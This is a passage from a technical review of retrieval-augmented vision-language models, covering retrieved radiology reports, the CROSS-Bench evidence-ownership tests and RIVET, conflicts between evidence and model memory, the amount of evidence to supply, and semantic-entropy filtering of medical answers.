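If the patient has fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and the retrieved report mentions fluid and a partly collapsed lung, J is 1/3. The researchers counted the false findings that remained available in the reports each filter kept, and the share of the patient's real findings that those reports still covered:

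| Filter | Reports kept | False findings available per study | Real findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% |
| Most similar report only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% |
| J of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% |
| J of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% |
| No finding that the patient lacks | 1.28 | 0.00 | 27% |

The 0.2 filter removed 61% of the false findings without losing any coverage. It also removed every abnormal report from the evidence for all 28 normal X-rays. The researchers simulated the filters on the retrieved reports and didn't generate new outputs with them, so these figures describe only the material in the prompt.

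The filter also uses the patient's real report, which doesn't exist yet when the system is in use. Idoko and colleagues acknowledge this and add that filtering on agreement with the real report is bound to reduce disagreement with it. They consider the unchanged coverage more informative, but it is also nearly guaranteed. When two reports mention five or fewer findings between them, one shared finding is enough to pass the 0.2 filter. The filter therefore mainly rejects reports that share no findings with the patient's, and removing those doesn't reduce coverage.

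Compared with using the single most similar report, the 0.4 filter kept slightly fewer reports, left about a third as many false findings and covered more of the real ones. A good disease filter would therefore be useful if something could replace the missing labels. The model's own image-only report can't do this because it omits so much that using it as the reference cut coverage to 16%. The researchers conclude that the filter needs a separate chest X-ray classifier, which they haven't built.

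These results are limited by the small size of the test. The 100 evaluation studies came from only 27 patients, so they are less independent than studies of 100 different patients would be. The pool held only 400 reports, and a search through all of MIMIC-CXR would find better matches. Idoko and colleagues point out that a small hospital with a few hundred past reports would be in the same position, and that such hospitals often have the fewest radiologists to catch the errors.

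The labels are automatic too, and small labelling choices can affect the results. An earlier version of the scoring used different vocabularies for the generated and real reports, so it counted every mention of "pulmonary edema" as a hallucination. CheXbert fixed that problem, but a finding that is visible in the image and missing from the radiologist's report still counts as unsupported. LLaVA-1.5 also dates from 2023 and has no special training in radiology. A current model might copy much less, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

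### Models built for radiology

Specialised systems show the same trade-off in a milder form. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a report generator on MIMIC-CXR and measured what each part contributed. Adding the retrieval module alone raised recall from 0.490 to 0.547 and F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. Adding two more modules, one that weighs the image against the retrieved text for each case and one that predicts which findings are present, lowered the hallucination rate to 39.1% and raised F1 to 0.483. So a system trained to handle retrieved reports can use them without a net increase in hallucinations, though the improvement over no retrieval is modest.

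Medical training alone doesn't prevent a model from relying too much on text. *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-Med with sections of the patient's own records, rather than retrieved reports, in the prompt. These sections included the reason for the scan and the comparison with earlier ones. With all of them in the prompt, the F1 score fell from 43 to 22 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and from 54 to 43 for fluid around the lungs, although some other findings improved. The remedy, an X-ray classifier that steers the model's choice of words, is the component that Idoko and colleagues' filter lacks.

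*AR-RRG* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses such a component to choose the reports themselves. A detector trained to find lesions (visible abnormalities) proposes a list of findings, and the system looks for past reports whose disease labels match the list. This resembles the disease filter but is usable in practice, because it relies on predicted labels instead of the true ones. On 3,403 test images, adding the matched report raised F1 over 14 labels only slightly, from 0.543 with the detector's findings alone to 0.548. Adding retrieved descriptive phrases for each lesion then lowered it to 0.526.

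A vote among similar cases worked better. The system takes the ten most similar past X-rays and adds a finding to its list if at least seven of them have it. F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.582, with 1,087 additional correct findings and 625 additional false ones. About 69% of the added findings of fluid around the lungs were correct, but only 25% of those of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Image similarity therefore does help with common findings when the collection is far larger than 400 studies and many of the similar cases agree. It works less well for rare findings, because few patients in any group of similar cases have them.

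Another approach is to change what the system retrieves. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RA-RRG*, had a language model break MIMIC-CXR reports into short key phrases and leave out comparisons with earlier scans. They then trained a retriever to pick the phrases that fit a new X-ray, and GPT-4o turned them into a report. When they retrieved whole sentences instead, 73% of the reports contained the word "unchanged", which makes no sense for a single image. With key phrases, 0.03% did. Cleaning the retrieval pool this way would remove much of the patient-specific text that LLaVA-1.5 copied.

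GPT-4o writes the report from the retrieved phrases, so it can't correct a finding that doesn't fit the image. Park and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.588 for the raw phrases and 0.585 for the finished reports. Precision stayed at about 0.52, meaning that nearly half of the reported findings weren't in the radiologist's report. Even so, the system's F1 slightly exceeded those of several specialised models, including M4CXR at 0.581, with less than a tenth of the training time. The retriever had learned to predict findings from images, so the system is closer to a classifier with a large vocabulary than to a method that reuses the report from a similar image.

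### Ranking reports by medical plausibility

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Making Medical Vision-Language Models Think Causally*, try to improve the ranking without access to the true labels. Their system, MCRAG, uses a graph of medical causes and effects. A vision-language model proposes links from paired images and reports, for example between a cloudy area in the lung and pneumonia, and people then remove the implausible ones. Each retrieved report R gets the score

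score(R) = (1 − α) log p(findings and diagnosis in R | image features) + α · similarity(image, R)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to plain similarity. A report that resembles the new case but describes a disease with no support in the image should therefore rank low.

On yes/no questions about MIMIC-CXR, MCRAG reached an accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 83.9% for RULE and 83.6% for MMed-RAG. Without the causal graph it scored 81.3%, which supports the idea that medical content is a better basis for choosing reports than similarity alone. But with an unpruned graph it scored 80.3%, slightly worse than with no graph, so the benefit depended on manual pruning. MCRAG also fine-tunes its model, so its results are a poor guide to how much better ranking could help an unmodified model.

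For full reports, Yang and colleagues give only text overlap with the radiologist's version, and they didn't test mismatched reports. Text overlap is a poor measure of hallucination. Park and colleagues show that the sentence "Bilateral pleural effusions are not present" scores 0.92 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, against a reference with the opposite meaning. In the *AR-RRG* tests, adding retrieved phrases nearly doubled one overlap score, BLEU-4, but the clinical F1 fell.

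Retrieval is particularly good at raising such scores because it supplies the local style. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the written findings of chest CT scans and asked it for the short conclusion. Adding similar past cases as examples raised ROUGE-1, another overlap score, from about 0.36 to between 0.44 and 0.47. The researchers warn that ROUGE-1 doesn't measure clinical correctness. A radiologist examined GPT-4o's 50 lowest-scoring conclusions and found that 37 had the wrong emphasis or redundant detail and only five contained hallucinations.

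### At another hospital

Fan and colleagues also tested their system on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China, while still retrieving reports from MIMIC-CXR. F1 dropped from 0.483 to 0.071. It was 0.049 without retrieval and 0.099 for their baseline model. With so few cases, the differences between these three scores are not meaningful. When the researchers supplied the findings from the real reports, F1 rose to 0.462 and the hallucination rate fell from 88% to 26%. The system's main weakness was probably recognising disease in unfamiliar images, and a filter that relies on predicted findings would share it.

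Two physicians reviewed the outputs for those patients, though the review wasn't properly blinded. They found unsupported comparisons with earlier scans in 9 of the system's reports, compared with 20 of the baseline's, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 7, compared with 15. LLaVA-1.5 had copied these kinds of patient-specific text from its neighbours. At least one incorrect or unsupported statement remained in 20 of the 22 reports.

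## Whether evidence moves the right answer: CROSS-Bench and tests of conflicting sources

A finding copied from another patient's report may be true of that patient, and the same mix-up can happen within a single photograph. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a boy in orange with a blue umbrella and a woman in black with a red one. If someone asks about the boy's umbrella and the system zooms in on the woman's by mistake, it may correctly read the colour as red, but that reading should not make "red" a more likely answer. If the question were about the woman's umbrella, the same reading should make "red" more likely.

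Accuracy alone can't show whether a system distinguishes the two umbrellas, because it may reach the right answer for other reasons. The CROSS-Bench benchmark therefore varies the link between the evidence and the question and measures how the probability of each candidate answer changes.

### Three requirements

All the measurements start from p⁰, the probabilities the model gives the candidate answers from the image and the question, without extra evidence.

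Utility means that valid evidence helps. The measure is the average gain in the log probability of the right answer:

utility = average of log [p(right answer, valid evidence) / p⁰(right answer)]

Specificity means that evidence loses its effect when its link to the question is broken. CROSS-Bench breaks the link by substituting the wrong object or the wrong reading, for example, or by scrambling which candidate the evidence supports. For each problem, the researchers take the break that moves the probabilities most:

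invalid effect = average of max ½ Σ |p(candidate, invalid evidence) − p⁰(candidate)|

Ownership means that when evidence becomes relevant to a different answer, its effect moves there. The researchers compare the rise of the newly supported answer with the rise that valid evidence gave the original one:

transfer = average of min(1, rise of new answer / original rise)

leakage = average of (remaining rise of old answer / original rise)

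Suppose the model starts with blue at 40%, red at 30% and green at 30%, and a view of the boy's umbrella raises blue to 70%. When the question and the evidence both switch to the woman's umbrella, the model gives red 48%, blue 43% and green 9%. Red has risen by 18 points and blue by 3. Dividing each by the original 30-point rise gives a transfer of 0.6 and a leakage of 0.1. A fall counts as a rise of zero.

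A system that ignored all evidence would score perfectly on specificity, and one that always boosted blue could score well on utility, but neither would show any transfer.

The benchmark has 28,000 problems about attributes, counts, spatial relations, and text or charts, each with two to five candidate answers. Of the 5,600 test problems, 960 support the full set of changes, and 707 of those allow a valid switch to another answer. The benchmark measures transfer only where valid evidence first raised the right answer by more than one percentage point, so each system's transfer score covers a slightly different set of problems.

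The main transfer test changes the question and the evidence together but still compares the result with p⁰ for the original question, so some of the rise in "red" could come from the new question. The researchers also ran a test that keeps the question fixed and changes only the evidence.

### RIVET, step by step

The same researchers built RIVET, which sits between the evidence and the model's decision. It works in four stages:

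1. Specify works out which facts the question needs, using the question and the candidate answers but not the image. Here it would be the colour of the umbrella that the boy is holding.
2. Preserve collects observations from the image, assigns each one to a role such as "the boy's umbrella", and has specialised readers interpret it. Each record keeps the source of the observation, the object it describes, a score for every candidate and the uncertainty of the reading.
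3. Compose goes through all the records separately for each candidate and produces new probabilities, p¹.
4. Bound sets how strongly the evidence counts, using a single number a between 0 and 1.

The final probabilities are

p² ∝ (p⁰)¹⁻ᵃ × (p¹)ᵃ

If blue and red are equally likely without the evidence, and the evidence makes blue nine times as likely as red, then a = 0.5 makes blue only three times as likely. Because the same a applies to every candidate, Bound can weaken the evidence's effect but can't shift it from blue to red. Letting Bound use a different value of a for each candidate raised accuracy from 71.3% to 71.6% but lowered transfer from 0.651 to 0.468.

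In RIVET, the underlying vision-language models and the readers stay frozen, but the researchers trained all of Compose and Bound, as well as the planner in Specify and the part of Preserve that assigns roles. To use RIVET, a developer also needs the model's probabilities for a fixed list of answers, which free text doesn't provide.

### Higher accuracy with the wrong candidate

These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on the 960 problems:

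| Use of the evidence | Accuracy | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | – | – |
| Pasted into the prompt | 70.7% | 0.107 | 0.899 |
| Unconstrained fusion | 84.6% | 0.072 | 0.657 |
| Matched control | 84.3% | 0.512 | 0.286 |
| RIVET | 83.3% | 0.651 | 0.205 |

The matched control has the same evidence, training and capacity as RIVET but pools the records without regard to the candidate it is scoring. RIVET's transfer is higher, at 0.651 against 0.512, and the advantage remains when both are scored on the same problems.

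The most accurate system, unconstrained fusion, has almost no transfer. Accuracy is measured on the original questions, where the evidence usually concerns the right object, so a system that learns "if blue appears in the evidence, answer blue" will do well without checking whose umbrella it is. Shuffling RIVET's records of which object each observation described preserved 4.6 of its 5.0 points of accuracy gain on the full test set but reduced transfer from 0.651 to 0.296.

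Pasting evidence into the prompt, the usual method in evidence-conditioned generation, did badly here. Accuracy rose by almost six points, but the average log probability of the right answer fell by 0.24, equivalent to losing about a fifth of its probability. The added text evidently corrected many answers but made the right answer much less likely in other cases.

RIVET and the matched control both score zero for invalid effect, the best possible result, probably because they share a structural check that discards evidence with a broken link. The check can't catch a wrong reading in a valid format, such as "red" recorded for the boy's blue umbrella. Such errors changed RIVET's probabilities, but less than half as much as they changed the control's.

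On all 5,600 test problems, RIVET raised accuracy by an average of 5.70 points across four models, from 65.8% to 71.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 5 points, compared with 18 on the 960-problem subset, so evidence seems to be unusually useful in that subset. On four other benchmarks, RIVET and the matched control scored within about half a point of each other.

The benefit of better ownership therefore shows up when the system has gathered evidence about the wrong thing, and is hard to see in ordinary accuracy. In the test with a fixed question, relevant evidence helped RIVET and the control about equally (log gains of 0.229 and 0.225), but evidence about the wrong object or role gave a gain of 0.022 in RIVET and 0.063 in the control. RIVET also had higher transfer on 320 problems written independently of the benchmark, but the difference could have been chance.

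### When the evidence contradicts the model's memory

CROSS-Bench tests whether evidence affects the right candidate answer. Evidence can also contradict what the model learned in training. If the product page gives the kettle's capacity as 1.5 litres but the model learned 1.7, its answer can match only one of them. Even a picture may not override what the model learned, as with the three-legged birds and, more recently, the edited images in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026).

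The format of the evidence affects the choice. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models passages that contradicted their remembered answers, either as ordinary text or as an image of the same text. To establish what a model remembered, they asked each question five times without evidence and kept it only if all five answers agreed. They then counted how often the model gave the passage's answer in all three of three tries, and compared the rates for image and text:

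gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

On each of two question sets, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text. Most gaps were below 10 in either direction, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 43 on one set, which means it followed the image 2.5 times as often. The gap is relative, so it can be large even for a model that rarely follows either source.

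The researchers also gave the models an image and a text that supported two different false answers. On one question set, swapping the order of the image and text reversed which one eight of the 13 models favoured, and seven of those eight favoured whichever came second. On the other set, the swap reversed the preferences of six models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from a gap of −69 with the image first to +74 with the text first.

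Telling the models to consider both sources wasn't a reliable fix. With the image first, it reduced Qwen's preference for text but raised GPT-5.4's gap from 2 to 71. Fine-tuning Qwen on conflicting evidence reduced its gap from 74 to 52 in one order and barely changed it in the other. A developer can make the behaviour more predictable by keeping the order and format constant, but that doesn't make the model choose the better source.

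Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, kept the false statement in text and varied how the question identified its subject. The prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then ask where "the Eiffel Tower" is or where the building in a photograph is. They used only cases where the model recognised the subject and knew the true fact.

Most of the seven models answered from memory more often when the question showed the subject in a picture than when it named the subject. For the country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2% of the time when the question named the building and 83% when it showed a photograph. For the artist of a work, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate rose from 4% to 52%. Some facts, such as birth years, showed little or no difference, and Gemma-3-27B had only small gaps throughout. Size alone doesn't explain Gemma-3-27B's results,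 since the larger Qwen and Ministral models still had gaps.

Paraselli and colleagues trace the difference to timing inside the network. Early and middle layers normally retrieve facts about a subject once the model has identified it. When the subject is a name, the model connects it to the conflicting statement early enough to suppress this retrieval. The model needs more layers to identify a subject in a photograph, so the retrieval still happens. When the researchers copied the image's representation from a later layer back into the first layer, the rate of answers from memory fell close to the rate for named subjects.

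Asking the model to reason step by step didn't close the gap. Putting the same photograph next to the false statement helped, but a different photograph of the same subject helped less.

The model's memory was right in this experiment because the researchers made the statements false. In normal use, the supplied text is often newer or more specific than what the model remembers, yet the model may ignore a product page supplied with a photograph.

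### Comparing conflicting passages with the image

When retrieved text conflicts with a model's memory, *CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the image to help decide which to trust, because neither is always reliable. The method needs no training and is designed for questions that require both a picture and outside knowledge, such as which genus a photographed mushroom belongs to.

The model first answers without retrieval and writes a background passage supporting its answer, so that what it remembers is in text it can compare with the three retrieved passages. For each of the four passages, it describes which features of the photograph bear on the passage's conclusion. It then summarises where the passages disagree and which visible details could resolve the disagreement. In the mushroom example, the passages imply different stems, so the summary includes the stem as a detail to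 check.

The system also weights individual sentences. An image-text encoder gives each sentence the score

relevance = ½ × [similarity(question, sentence) + similarity(image, sentence)]

The system first rewrites the question to make clear what it refers to in the image. It then advances the model's position counter by 0.5 instead of 1 for each token in a low-scoring sentence, so those sentences take up less room in the model's representation of the prompt. As it generates the answer, the system also adjusts how much the passages influence each token, based on how strongly they conflict with the model's own predictions.

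On 10,000 questions from the InfoSeek benchmark, Hong and colleagues report that ordinary retrieval changed 10.53% of answers from right to wrong and 16.82% from wrong to right. With CC-VQA, the figures were 7.69% and 18.63%. The paper doesn't define the denominators consistently, and a net gain of six points doesn't match the 18-point gain it reports for retrieval on the full benchmark. The comparison between the two methods is probably more reliable than the percentages. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 41.4% to 45.0%, and about half of that gain came from the comparison with the image.

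The researchers also inserted the correct section into the retrieved material. With it, ordinary retrieval reached 55.3% accuracy and CC-VQA reached 66.5%, so even CC-VQA got a third of the answers wrong with the right text in the prompt.

CC-VQA takes at least seven model calls per question: one for the memory passage, four for the comparisons, one for the summary and one for the answer. The same model handles every call, so if it misreads the stem of the mushroom, it may settle the conflict in favour of the wrong passage. *Vis-Poison* (2026) warns that someone who tampers with the source collection can steer the answers, so how far the evidence can be trusted depends on who can change the collection.

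### Recording the evidence before reasoning

When the retrieved sources are images, such as scanned pages or slides, the model also has to find the relevant details in each one. *VisRAG2.0* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with EVisRAG, which makes the model first describe the retrieved images, then record the relevant evidence from each, reason from those records and answer. If an image doesn't help, the model writes "no relevant information", and if none of the evidence is sufficient, it should decline to answer.

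One example requires finding the only chemist in a list of people. EVisRAG rejects the irrelevant pages and writes down that Richard W. Mann is the "Chief Chemist". A competing model picks a director of agricultural research.

On five benchmarks of charts, slides and documents, average accuracy rose from 54.2% for plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 75.5% for the trained version of EVisRAG. The prompt alone raised it to 62.4%, so training accounts for more than half of the gain. The prompt helped InternVL3-8B less, raising its average from 57.7% to 60.5% and lowering its accuracy on one of the five benchmarks. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.7% without EVisRAG, so switching to it gave much of the same gain as training the older model.

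The accuracy figures count a refusal as correct when the retrieved pages don't contain the answer. This matters most on the chart benchmark, where retrieval found enough evidence for only 59% of the questions. Plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.3% there, but Sun and colleagues report that it answered only 24.3% of all the questions correctly from sufficient evidence. The remaining 32 points must be correct refusals, so a model can look moderately accurate on this benchmark largely because it often declines to answer.

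The written records let a user check whether the quoted detail is on the page, but they don't prove that it determined the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of images that differed by one object. The models' written reasoning sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the prediction a lot, and mentioned one whose removal changed it little.

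### How much evidence to supply

Retrieving more pages makes it likelier that one of them contains the answer, but it also adds irrelevant and conflicting material. Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues (2026), in *IRPAPERS*, measured the effect on 180 questions about scientific papers. With page images as evidence, the share of correct answers was:

| Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A similar but wrong page | 12% |
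| The top retrieved page | 40% |
| The correct page | 68% |
| The top five retrieved pages | 71% |

Their open image retriever ranked the right page first for only 43% of questions but had it in the top five for 78%, which probably explains most of the gain from 40% to 71%. The researchers suggest that related pages also supply useful context, since five pages did better than the correct page alone, but with page images that difference is only about five questions. The researchers work for Weaviate, which sells a database for this kind of retrieval, but the low score for a wrong page does little to promote its product. *CrossModalQA* (2026) similarly reports that, on questions requiring several articles and images, retrieval errors left every multimodal retrieval system tested scoring below GPT-4o answering from memory.

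More evidence stops helping at some point. In *MAVIS* (2025), a test of long answers with cited sources, support for the answers improved as the number of retrieved documents rose to 15, then fell slightly as more were added.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?*, found that adding even a second or third retrieved page can lower accuracy. They tested diffusion language models, which fill in several positions of the answer at once instead of writing one token at a time. Going from one page to three raised the share of questions for which the prompt included a page with the answer from 35% to 48%, averaged over five benchmarks. But accuracy, averaged over three models, fell from 24.6% to 21.0%. One of the models, Dream-VL, was an exception and did best with two pages.

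Pages that supported a different answer did the most damage. Suppose one page gives a date as 12 March and another as 15 April, and the model has a 70% chance of following the first page. If it chooses the day and the month independently, 42% of its answers will be dates that appear on neither page (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A model that writes one token at a time can take the day into account when it chooses the month. In a controlled test, an ordinary Qwen model almost never mixed the sources, so the earlier result is a poor guide to how many pages most vision-language models can handle.

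To address this, Wang and colleagues keep the top page and add at most one other. Before generating an answer, their system checks whether the extra page makes the model's first guess more certain than a blank page of the same size would. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.62 points over the best fixed number of pages. But the system also cut dense documents into smaller regions, which helped on its own. On the two chart benchmarks, where the researchers didn't cut up the pages, the system scored an average of 0.2 points lower than the best fixed number. Relying on certainty is also risky when the top page is wrong, because a second page with the same error would make the model more certain.

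The resolution of the pages can matter as much as their number. In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) supplied only the correct pages and varied the number of visual tokens, the units into which the model divides an image. Accuracy rose from 65.7% with about 1,000 tokens per question to 80.0% with 16,000 and 81.0% with 32,000. Five existing retrieval methods used fewer than 3,000 on average under the same image processing. Covering everything outside the relevant regions in white added two points at 16,000 tokens, although the researchers used the benchmark's own annotations to find those regions. If the total number of tokens is fixed, every extra page reduces the detail available for the others, so ten pages sharing 16,000 tokens would get an average of 1,600 each.

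## Repeated answers as a filter in radiology

Detectors, retrieved reports and supplied pages all add information from outside the model. A hospital that uses a commercial model through the developer's interface may have none of these, but it can ask the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this disagreement by meaning rather than wording, and tested the idea on text-only models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A group at the university hospital in Aachen then tried it on medical images in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025).

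### From fifteen answers to one number

The method first sorts the answers into groups by meaning, because differently worded answers, such as "left pleural effusion" and "fluid around the left lung", can mean the same thing. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A language model makes this judgement, and in the Aachen study it was the same model that had written the answers.

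Two answers are grouped together only if each entails the other. A narrowed artery in the thigh entails "peripheral artery disease", but not the reverse, so these two answers end up in different groups. This can be too strict, because a model that alternates between them would look uncertain even if both were acceptable. *Revolution or risk?*, an earlier test of GPT-4V and the source of some of the Aachen images, accepted the general diagnosis as correct in cases like this.

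Each group's share pᵢ is the number of answers in it divided by the total. The score is the entropy of these shares:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

This version of semantic entropy is called "discrete" because it only counts answers. The original also uses the probabilities the model gave to the words, which a developer may not make available. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

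Suppose a model gives 15 answers about a chest X-ray, and 12 of them mean pneumonia, two mean fluid around the lungs and one means a tumour:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × log₁₀(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 12 | 0.800 | 0.078 |
| Fluid | 2 | 0.133 | 0.117 |
| Tumour | 1 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Total | 15 | 1 | 0.273 |

The score is 0 when all 15 answers agree and log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18, when they all differ. Wienholt and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6, roughly a quarter and a half of the maximum, and rejected any question that scored higher. The example passes both, though it passes the 0.3 cut-off only narrowly. If one more answer had been tumour instead of pneumonia, the score would have been 0.332 and the question would have failed the 0.3 cut-off.

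These cut-offs are more lenient than they sound. A nine-to-six split between two diagnoses scores 0.292, so a model can contradict its main answer in six of 15 runs and still pass the strict filter. Under the lenient cut-off of 0.6, a split of 4, 4, 4 and 3 among four diagnoses scores 0.599 and passes. The lenient filter therefore rejects a question only if the answers have at least five different meanings, so it never rejects a yes/no question if the model always answers yes or no.

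The base of the logarithm also matters. With natural logarithms, the pneumonia example scores 0.628 and fails both cut-offs. A developer who copied the 0.3 cut-off into code that uses natural logarithms would accept only unanimous answers and splits of 14 to one.

### Results on 706 questions

The Aachen researchers used two public collections. One was the test set of VQA-Med 2019, which has 500 images from a teaching archive and one question about each. The questions are split equally among the type of scan ("modality"), the plane of the image, the organ and the abnormality. The other had 206 clinical images, each with a diagnosis that four radiologists had agreed on.

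GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0 and once at 0.1. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random. The system used the 15 high-temperature answers only to compute the entropy. If the question passed this filter, the system kept the low-temperature answer rather than taking a vote among the 15. A medical student graded the answers and referred doubtful cases to two radiologists.

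| Model | Cut-off | Questions answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 706 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 706 | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 68.3% |

Two of these figures differ from the published ones. For GPT-4.1 at 0.3, Wienholt and colleagues give 63.8%, but their results for the two collections combine to give 68.3%, which also matches their stated gain of 13.5 points. For GPT-4o at 0.6, they give 62.9%, but the same two calculations give 65.9%. Both misprints remain in the journal version, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026).

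GPT-4o's accuracy rose by almost 25 points, but it answered fewer than half of the questions. At the 0.3 cut-off, the filter rejected 262 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers and 110 of its 365 right ones. It rejected fewer of GPT-4.1's answers, removing 161 of 319 wrong ones and 46 of 387 right ones.

GPT-4.1 does slightly better than GPT-4o when both answer the same number of questions, as they do with GPT-4.1 at 0.3 and GPT-4o at 0.6, where each answers 499. GPT-4o looks more reliable in the 0.3 rows because GPT-4.1 varies its answers less, so the same cut-off rejects fewer of GPT-4.1's answers. Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each model, using data set aside for the purpose.

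The filter cost about $0.72 per question at the assumed prices. The 15 answers cost $0.11, and the other $0.61 went on entailment checks, because the system checked every pair of answers in both directions (15 × 14 = 210 checks). Since GPT-4o answered only 47% of the questions at the strict cut-off, each answer that a doctor would see cost about $1.52.

Farquhar and colleagues reduce the number of checks by comparing each new answer with just one member of each existing group. If all 15 answers agree, this takes 28 checks instead of 210 and reduces the cost of checking to about eight cents, although some checks can't start until earlier ones finish.

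Wienholt and colleagues estimate the total time at about 6 seconds, based on two rounds of parallel calls at an average of 3 seconds each. This is probably too low, because each round lasts as long as its slowest call, and single calls varied by about 2 seconds around the average.

### Harder categories or better selection

A filter like this can raise accuracy in two ways. It can reject most of the questions in a hard category, or it can tell right answers from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty. The breakdown of GPT-4o's results on VQA-Med, where accuracy rose from 59.0% to 79.0%, makes it possible to separate the two:

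| Category | Correct before | Kept at 0.3 | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 81.6% | 114 of 125 | 84.2% |
| Plane | 71.2% | 105 of 125 | 79.0% |
| Organ | 69.6% | 75 of 125 | 77.3% |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 11 of 125 | 36.4% |

The filter threw out 91% of the abnormality questions, which GPT-4o nearly always got wrong. Now imagine a filter that keeps the same number of questions from each category but picks them at random. Its expected accuracy is each category's original accuracy, weighted by the number of questions kept:

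(114 × 81.6% + 105 × 71.2% + 75 × 69.6% + 11 × 13.6%) / 305 = 72.6%

So 13.6 of the 20 points come from dropping hard categories, and the other 6.4 come from better selection within categories. Both make the remaining answers more trustworthy, but only the 6.4 points are evidence that the filter can tell wrong answers from right ones among similar questions, which a radiologist with a single type of question would need.

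For GPT-4.1 the same calculation splits a gain of 12.9 points into 11.2 from dropping hard categories and 1.7 from selection.

A much simpler rule, refusing every abnormality question and answering everything else without repeated sampling, does surprisingly well. It would leave 375 questions to answer. GPT-4o would get 74.1% of them right, somewhat less than the 79.0% it reached on 305 questions with the entropy filter. GPT-4.1 would get 80.0% right, more than the 76.1% it reached with the filter on almost the same number of questions (373).

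With the filter, GPT-4o answered almost no questions about abnormalities. Of the 305 questions it still answered, 294 were about the type of scan, the plane or the organ. A tool that won't discuss abnormalities isn't much use to a radiologist, who can already see what kind of scan is on the screen.

The evidence for the filter is stronger in the collection of clinical diagnoses. GPT-4.1's accuracy there rose from 34.5% to 45.2% at the strict cut-off, and the mix of CT, MRI, X-ray and angiography images that the filter kept was no easier than the original mix. Nearly all of the 10.8-point gain therefore came from selecting questions within each image type. Each type contains both easy and hard diagnoses, so some of the gain could again come from the filter removing hard ones. GPT-4o gained 14.3 points on the same collection but answered only 29 of the 206 questions, and the 95% confidence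 interval for that gain runs from −2.7 to 31.5 points.

GPT-4o's gain on the two collections combined, 24.6 points, is larger than its gain on either one, because the filter rejected 86% of the difficult diagnoses and only 39% of the easier VQA-Med questions. Across all eight categories, about 18 points of the gain come from the changed mix of questions and about 7 from selection. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring each group of questions separately and averaging the results.

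### Stable wrong answers

GPT-4.1's answers passed the strict filter on 31 of the 125 abnormality questions, and three of those answers (9.7%) were right. On the 94 questions that the filter rejected, it was right 13 times (14%). The difference could be chance with numbers this small, but there is no sign that stable answers were more accurate than unstable ones. Abnormality questions are the ones on which a doctor would most want a warning.

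Some of the 31 may have been splits like nine to six. Others can be unanimous. In one published example, GPT-4o wrongly described a scan as a "noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero.

Fifteen answers from one model are less independent than fifteen opinions from different doctors, because the only randomness is in how the model's words are sampled. The step that turns the image into vectors normally gives the same result every time, so if it loses a small fracture, that fracture is missing from all fifteen runs. Every run then relies on the same remaining clues and the same language prior, and all fifteen may well give the same wrong diagnosis.

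More samples don't help with this. As their number grows, each group's share approaches the probability qᵢ that the model gives an answer with that meaning, and the score approaches

−Σ qᵢ log₁₀ qᵢ

This formula doesn't use the correct diagnosis. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong diagnosis 95% of the time and the right one 5% of the time. With 15 samples, all 15 will be wrong in 46% of attempts, giving a score of 0, and 14 will be wrong in another 37%, giving a score of 0.106. With 1,500 samples, the score will settle close to 0.086. The question passes either way, and the extra samples only measure more precisely how strongly the model favours the wrong diagnosis.

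Extra samples can reduce the role of luck, since an uncertain model will sometimes give the same answer several times in a row. Fifteen samples are plenty, because a model that gives its most likely answer 70% of the time will give it 15 times in a row only about once in 200 attempts.

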